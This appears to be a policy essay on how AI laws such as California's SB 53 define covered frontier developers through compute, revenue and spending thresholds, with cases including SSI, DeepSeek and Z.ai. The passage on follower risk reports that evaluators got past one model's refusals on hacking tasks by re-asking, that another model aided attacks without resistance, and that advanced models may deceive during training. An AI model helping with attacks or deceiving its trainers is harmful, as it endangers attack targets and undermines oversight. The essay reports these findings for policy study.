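More models are covered when the leaders improve faster. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one index, on which the best score has risen about 14 points a year since reasoning models appeared in September 2024. At that rate, a model up to 14 points behind the leader is still within a year of it. For models without this kind of reasoning, the rate was 6 points a year, so a model could trail by only 6 points and stay within a year of the leader. *Frontier AI Auditing* warns that a slowdown could leave very few systems in scope. If the leaders stopped improving altogether, though, others could eventually catch up and enter the group again.

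The definition may also miss specialised models with dangerous abilities, because they can do badly on general benchmarks, so the appendix suggests adding separate thresholds for particular risks. As with any test of abilities, a developer can't know before training whether a model will qualify, and under this definition a competitor's release can change the result afterwards. The appendix acknowledges that compute, revenue and spending are easier to administer and more predictable for companies, which helps explain why laws use them. It proposes the year-based definition for research and policy discussion, and says that any threshold written into law should be easy to change.

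It suggests handling mistakes by letting technically skilled regulators grant quick exemptions. This could help a small developer whose model performs well but poses little risk. It would also give officials discretion, which the fixed thresholds in SB 53 avoid.

### Whether coverage changes the number of developers

All these counts assume that the law does not affect the number of models or developers. Kumar and Manning note that rules may discourage developers from releasing models above the threshold, which would make their forecast too high. Epoch AI leaves the effect of regulation out of its projections and names the number of developers as a subject for future work. *Frontier AI Auditing* warns that small start-ups unable to undergo even a basic audit might not launch their products. None of them measures these effects.

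Compliance is most likely to deter a developer when it costs a lot relative to the training run. Suppose the duties cost $20 million a year. A run of 10^26 operations costs about $190 million at October 2026 prices, so compliance adds roughly 10%. If operations per dollar grow by a factor of 1.49 each year, the same run costs about $58 million three years later, and compliance adds a third. If a fixed compute threshold is the only test, the same duties become a heavier burden each year for the smallest covered developers.

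Money tests limit this effect even if they don't keep the covered group steady. A $20 million compliance cost can't exceed 20% of the compute cost of a covered run under a $100 million cost threshold, or 4% of yearly revenue under a $500 million revenue threshold. This limit is a better argument for money tests than the expectation that they will keep the number of covered developers constant. The limit applies only to duties that the money test removes, so a small developer in SB 53's lower tier still has to publish its basic report.

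The effect also depends on when duties begin. If they begin only at release, a company might keep a model for internal use, where it could still pose a risk. If they begin at the start of training, the company might train a smaller model instead. In the first case, Kumar and Manning's forecast would include one model fewer, but the company would still be a frontier developer under SB 53.

Coverage could also encourage mergers. A laboratory about to cross the revenue threshold could avoid much of the cost of setting up a safety team by selling itself to a large competitor that already has one. The purchase would reduce the number of separate developers without reducing the number of models. But the estimated saving is small compared with the price of chips, and access to the buyer's computing power would usually be a much stronger reason to sell.

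## Which developers the money tests leave out

The group of developers a test covers can stay the same size for years and still omit others whose models are just as capable. A revenue test omits laboratories that have nothing to sell or began selling too recently to meet the threshold. A spending test covers many of these laboratories, but neither test covers a developer that has trained a capable model at very low cost.

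### Large funds and no sales

Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, co-founded Safe Superintelligence (SSI) in 2024. The company plans to release no products until it has built superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms experts in almost every field, according to JNS's *Israel-raised pioneer’s Safe Superintelligence startup raises $2b*, which relays Wall Street Journal reporting. In July 2026, Exame's *Nvidia investe na startup mais secreta da IA, que não tem produto* reported that SSI had given no public demonstrations in two years, yet was worth about $32 billion.

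Nvidia bought a stake in SSI that month. Dina's *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute* (2026) reported that the money should let SSI increase its computing power tenfold within 12 months. Reports differ on the amount. 余's *英伟达给 GPT 之父Ilya Sutskever花了50亿美元* (2026) put it at $5 billion. The Insider's *Nvidia вложила несколько миллиардов долларов в ИИ-стартап экс-научного директора OpenAI Ильи Суцкевера* said only that Nvidia had invested several billion dollars, on top of more than $3 billion that SSI had raised earlier. A month later, Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) put the total raised at $7 billion, which leaves less than $4 billion for Nvidia's investment.

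None of this money counts as revenue. The income of an investor such as Nvidia or Alphabet counts only if that investor controls SSI. The table shows which tests could place SSI under a law's main duties before it sells anything.

| Test | Training compute | AI spending | Revenue | Could cover SSI without sales |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SB 53, upper tier | More than 10^26 | No test | More than $500 million in the preceding year | No |
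| FRONTIER Act, middle tier | More than 10^26 | At least $1 billion over 36 months | More than $50 million over 36 months | No |
| ARI | At least 10^26 | At least $100 million on training in the past year | No test | Yes |
| Anthropic, June 2026 | More than 10^25 | More than $1 billion a year on research | Not needed if spending is high enough | Yes |
| Ball and Ramakrishnan | No test | More than $1 billion last year, or planned this year | No test | Yes |

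SSI's spending is not public. If it spent $100 million on compute in the year before Nvidia's investment, ten times as much compute at the same unit price would cost $1 billion. Cheaper chips would reduce that cost, and a 12-month expansion starting in July would split it across two calendar years. SSI could therefore be close to the $1 billion threshold without crossing it in either year.

It is also uncertain whether SSI will train a model with more than 10^26 operations. According to Exame, Sutskever argues that AI has moved from an age of scaling, in which more data and chips were enough, to an age of research that depends on new ideas. A laboratory that takes this view might spend heavily on many small experiments, and only Ball and Ramakrishnan's test would cover it. Even that test might not, because their definition, like SB 53's, assumes a model that learns from a broad range of data.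 余 describes Sutskever's interest in learning methods closer to the brain's, and a system that learned well from a small, narrow dataset might fall outside both definitions.

If SSI did cross 10^26 operations, SB 53 would place it in the lower tier, and it would not have to publish a basic report until it made a model available to someone else. It would still have to report serious incidents, but California might not know that SSI was a frontier developer. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, point out that SB 53 has no registration system for identifying covered developers. They add that a model kept inside the company doesn't attract the users, researchers and journalists who can notice problems with a product on the market. SSI is secretive even by the industry's standards. According to JNS, it makes job candidates put their phones in a signal-blocking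 cage before they enter its offices.

SSI is an extreme case, but other start-ups also have far more money than sales. 余 names Mira Murati's Thinking Machines Lab as another young laboratory that Nvidia has supplied with money and computing power.

### Growth that last year's accounts miss

Anthropic had many customers in 2025, but its revenue in 2023 and 2024 was too low for SB 53's upper tier. Even if the law had been in force earlier, the company would not have become a large frontier developer until January 2026.

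In the meantime, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, Opus 4.1 in August and Opus 4.5 in November. Nobody outside the company knows whether these models exceeded 10^26 operations. Epoch AI's speculative 2025 estimate put Opus 4 above that level, but its more recent table gives no figure. If the models did exceed the threshold, Anthropic would have had to publish only seven basic facts about each. It was publishing a safety framework voluntarily, so the delay would have mattered little, but it would matter more for an equally fast-growing company that preferred to publish nothing.

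The FRONTIER Act's middle tier would have closed most of this gap, because Anthropic had probably met both the tier's revenue and spending tests by January 2025. Anthropic would have become a large developer as soon as it started training its first model above 10^26 operations.

xAI merged with the social network X in March 2025 and with SpaceX in February 2026. Elon Musk already controlled all three companies before the mergers, so SpaceX's revenue would have put xAI in the upper tier as soon as it began training Grok-3, in about November 2024.

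Without the affiliate rule, xAI would have needed more than $500 million in sales of its own in 2024 to qualify in 2025. It was a private company and published no accounts that would show whether it passed that figure. With the rule, xAI would have entered the upper tier about 14 months before Anthropic, because its affiliates' income from rockets and satellites would have counted.

### Cheap models a few months behind

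Two Chinese developers released open-weight models in 2026 that come close to the frontier. DeepSeek released V4-Pro in April, and Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June. Sexton counted DeepSeek V4 among seven frontier models in May, but it almost certainly isn't one under SB 53.

According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters but uses only 49 billion for each token, and DeepSeek trained it on 33 trillion tokens. At six operations per active parameter per token, training took about 9.7 × 10^24 operations, roughly a tenth of SB 53's threshold. On H100s running at 40% of their peak speed, that much computing would cost about $19 million on the American market at the October 2026 transaction price. This figure does not measure what DeepSeek paid.

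The estimate leaves out the later stages of training, in which DeepSeek fine-tuned separate specialist models and then distilled them into one. Those stages would have to use more than nine times as much compute as the main run to bring the total above 10^26. But V4-Pro's main run is only 3% below the EU's threshold of 10^25, so the later stages may well have taken the total over it.

GLM-5.2's training compute is harder to estimate. *GLM-5* (2026) reports that GLM-5, an earlier model in the series, used 40 billion of its 744 billion parameters for each token. If GLM-5.2 is the same size, Z.ai would have had to train it on more than 400 trillion tokens to reach 10^26 operations, over 12 times the 33 trillion that DeepSeek used. At that size, training on 33 trillion tokens would take about 7.9 × 10^24 operations and cost about $15 million. Neither company appears to meet SB 53's compute test,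 so their revenue makes no difference under that law.

*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), measures how far these models trail the leaders at hacking. On 70 short tasks, such as finding and exploiting a flaw in a program, GLM-5.2 performed about as well as the best models from four months earlier, and V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older. AISI also had the models attempt a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which it estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older.

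AISI puts the overall lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. V4-Pro lagged further on the long attack, scoring below Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not a leading model at hacking. AISI gives the long attacks less weight because it has only a few of them. The simulated networks had no active defenders, so the results don't show that either model could break into a well-protected company.

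For general ability, Epoch AI finds an average lag of four months since January 2026. Its previous estimate was three months, so the general gap grew slightly while the hacking gap shrank. The hacking trend may since have reversed. AISI and its American counterpart later tested Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, and The Decoder reported that it beat GLM-5.2 but trailed the leading American models by a wide margin. AISI had cautioned that its July result did not predict whether open-weight models would match the large jump that closed models made in April.

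A model's training compute can be a poor guide to its ability. The table uses Epoch AI's estimates of training compute, converted into dollars at the October 2026 transaction price, and Epoch's index of general ability.

| Model | Release | Training compute | Cost of that compute | Index score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10^25 | $40 million | 126 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5 × 10^26 (speculative) | $960 million | 147 |
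| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10^25 (speculative) | $127 million | 150 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | 4.2 × 10^24 | $8 million | 146 |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 5.8 × 10^24 | $11 million | 148 |

Kimi K2.5 came out six months after Grok 4 and scored about the same, with roughly 1/86 of the estimated compute. That ratio is too uncertain to use as a rate of progress, because xAI hasn't confirmed the figure for Grok 4 and may have used its compute inefficiently. But even if the estimate for Grok 4 were ten times too high, Kimi K2.5 would have used only about an eighth as much compute as Grok 4.

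Better training methods bring a given ability below a cost threshold faster than below a compute threshold, because two factors determine the cost:

- cost of an ability = operations needed × price per operation

Better methods reduce the number of operations needed to train a model with a given ability, and cheaper chips reduce the price of each operation. Suppose training such a model takes 2 × 10^26 operations today and costs about $385 million. If each year the number of operations halves and the price per operation falls by a factor of 1.49, then two years later training takes 5 × 10^25 operations and costs about $43 million. A developer could then train the model without crossing either of SB 1047's thresholds.

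DeepSeek's models show this happening within one company. V4-Flash took about 2.5 × 10^24 operations to train, about 40% fewer than Epoch AI's estimate for V3.2, yet before later training it beat V3.2 on most of the tests in *DeepSeek-V4*. By September, *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) had reported a model that matched V4-Pro, also before later training, while using 8 or 16 billion parameters for each token instead of 49 billion. DeepSeek ran these tests itself, so they are weaker evidence than AISI's.

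Low prices also weaken revenue as a measure of how widely people use a model. Using the developers' advertised prices, AISI calculated that tasks both models solved every time cost $12.50 each with Opus 4.5 and $0.28 with V4-Pro. At those prices, a company would reach $500 million in revenue after 40 million tasks with Opus 4.5 and about 1.8 billion with V4-Pro. Anyone who downloads V4-Pro's weights can also run it without paying DeepSeek.

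### Building on someone else's model

A company can also obtain a powerful model by taking an open-weight one and training it further. *SLAI T-Rex* (2026), for example, describes further training that adjusts all of the DeepSeek-V4 models' parameters. Two clauses of SB 53 treat this kind of work differently.

A model's compute total includes the original training run, but a developer qualifies as a frontier developer only through computing power that "the person has used, or intends to use", in the wording that Counsel Stack reproduces. Suppose one company publishes a model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations, and a second company adds 2 × 10^25 operations of reinforcement learning. The total is 1.1 × 10^26 operations, which is above the 10^26 threshold for a frontier model. But neither company used more than 10^26 operations itself, so the model has no frontier developer and nobody has to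 report on it.

California could argue instead that the first company's compute counts toward the second company's total, which would make the second company a frontier developer. The definition of a developer refers to the "technical specifications" in the clause on models, and that clause includes the rule for adding up compute. The words "the person has used" count against this reading, and they seem to be all that keeps a hospital that lightly fine-tunes a very large model from being classed as a frontier developer. It is also unclear who has "used" the compute if the second company pays the first to do the extra training on the first company's chips.

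On the narrower reading, a company could add almost 10^26 operations to someone else's model, at a cost of about $190 million, without taking on any duties. This would be true whatever its revenue, for a bank as much as for a start-up. SB 53 has no separate threshold for fine-tuning, unlike SB 1047.

A legislature could close the gap by attributing the combined total to whoever made the last major modification. It would have to set a minimum for "major", or anyone who fine-tuned a frontier model on a single chip would become a frontier developer. A minimum based on compute or cost would still miss the removal of safeguards, the dangerous change that needs the least compute and money.

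### Donations, public money and foreign companies

Some laboratories don't depend on customers or investors. The Allen Institute for AI is a non-profit, and the government of Abu Dhabi funds the Technology Innovation Institute, which develops the Falcon models. If either trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, its tier under SB 53 would depend on what counts as gross revenue, a term the law doesn't define.

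American non-profits normally record donations as revenue, but companies don't record money from selling their shares as revenue. A non-profit that received $600 million from a donor might therefore become a large frontier developer the following January, while a start-up that raised $600 million from investors would stay in the lower tier. A non-profit's accounts can show a five-year pledge all at once, so it might count as a large frontier developer for only one year. For a state laboratory, someone would have to decide whether public funding counts as revenue and whether a government that controls the laboratory is an affiliate. A test based on research spending avoids these questions because the result doesn't depend on where the money came from.

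No threshold can solve the problem of enforcing the law against foreign developers. If California lowered its compute threshold to 10^24 operations, DeepSeek and Z.ai would legally become frontier developers. The state could put pressure on them if they had offices, assets or many paying customers there. It could do little about a company that only published its weights from China, and a spending test would require accounts that American auditors might never see. California could regulate the American companies that host such models, but people could still download the weights elsewhere. Developers in California would comply with the lower threshold whether or not foreign ones did, so the burden could fall mostly on small domestic laboratories.

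### How much risk a follower adds

Supporters of narrow coverage can argue that a developer several months behind the leaders adds little new risk. By the time it catches up, the leaders have tested similar models and published their findings, and the public has some experience of what can go wrong. Ball and Ramakrishnan add that the most advanced models may pose different kinds of risk, such as sophisticated deception during training. Familiar dangers may also be greater in these models, since a model that can act more independently may, for example, give more help to someone making a biological weapon.

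Leaving out a developer that trails the leaders adds little risk if it keeps its model closed. A malicious user gains little from a model that has similar safeguards and roughly the same abilities as one a competitor has offered for four months. The risk is greater with open weights, because the trailing developer may be the first to make an ability available without effective safeguards. V4-Pro occasionally refused AISI's hacking tasks, but the testers got past this by asking again a few times. Kimi K3 helped with attacks without any resistance, according to The Decoder. Nobody can withdraw an open-weight model after release, so the leaders' head start only postpones this risk.

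Followers' models are also becoming more useful. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) judge that Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 can do many of the coding tasks that brought Anthropic more than $65 billion in annualised revenue. They believe nobody used the open-weight models of early 2025 for economically valuable work. A model that can do this coding for legitimate customers can probably also do more for criminals than those earlier models could.

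Regulators' limited capacity is a better reason for leaving some followers out. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that even with unlimited money, regulators would lack time, attention and technical skill. A lower compute threshold would use these up quickly. A threshold of 4 × 10^24 operations would cover DeepSeek-V3.2, but also every model trained with as much compute as GPT-4, which took five times as much as DeepSeek-V3.2 and scores 20 points lower on Epoch AI's index. Far fewer followers are near the frontier. Four Chinese companies, Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai, account for most of the highest-scoring open-weight models in Epoch AI's table. A regulator that can supervise five leading American laboratories could at least test the best models from these four companies.

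Testing a finished model can be cheap compared with supervising its developer. AISI ran the 32-step attack ten times with each model, at an estimated $46 a run for GLM-5.2 and $1.19 for V4-Pro. Experts who can build the tests and interpret the results are scarce, but they can use the same tests on many models.

If dangerous abilities become widespread, protecting potential targets may achieve more than regulating each developer. Ball and Ramakrishnan recommend using frontier models to strengthen critical infrastructure. They warn that the alternative, strict rules on who may possess or use powerful models, would threaten personal liberty and might not work without international cooperation. Their argument is persuasive for hacking, because a hospital that fixes a flaw in its network is safer from attacks using any model, including one whose foreign developer ignores American law.

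AISI describes the gap between closed and open models as time for defenders to prepare, but a four-month gap is too short for an organisation that updates its systems once a year. Defences against biological weapons, such as vaccines, usually take longer to develop than software fixes. Defenders would also benefit from knowing which abilities are about to become freely available, and requiring followers to test their models before release is one way to find out.

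### Designation by a regulator

The European Commission can designate models trained with fewer than 10^25 operations based on their abilities, so it could cover a capable model regardless of its developer's finances. V4-Pro and GLM-5.2 are obvious candidates for such a review. Sexton argues that in the United States, the federal government should hold this kind of power because developers release frontier models across state and national borders.

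Designation could also cover a model that a second company has trained further, because it wouldn't depend on how much compute each company had used. It would be less useful against a foreign company that ignored the decision. It could also come too late to stop a model from spreading. AISI published its results about a month after Z.ai released GLM-5.2, which is fast for a government body, but by then anyone could have downloaded the model. Designation at that point could not recall any copies already downloaded, but it could still require the developer to report incidents and to assess its next model before release.

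Developers would also find it hard to predict the outcome. If the rule designated any model less than six months behind the leaders at hacking, V4-Pro would qualify on AISI's short tasks but not on the long attack. A regulator would have to choose between the two measures, and a developer could reasonably dispute a choice that went against it.

Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that it might be reasonable to regulate any developer whose model clearly shows certain highly dangerous abilities, though they would apply such a rule cautiously while experts still disagree about how to recognise those abilities. They object that a developer could avoid designation by not looking for dangerous abilities, but this wouldn't work if the regulator did the testing.

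SSI would be the hardest case for a regulator with this power, because it has no public model to test. Kwon and Casper describe the same difficulty in a federal bill from 2025, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which would let officials demand a developer's code, data and model weights. Officials would first have to know which companies to investigate, and a spending threshold could help identify them. For example, the law could require every company that spent more than $100 million a year on AI research to register, with no further duties until the regulator had examined its models. Registration would cost a start-up very little, so the threshold could be much lower than $1 billion.
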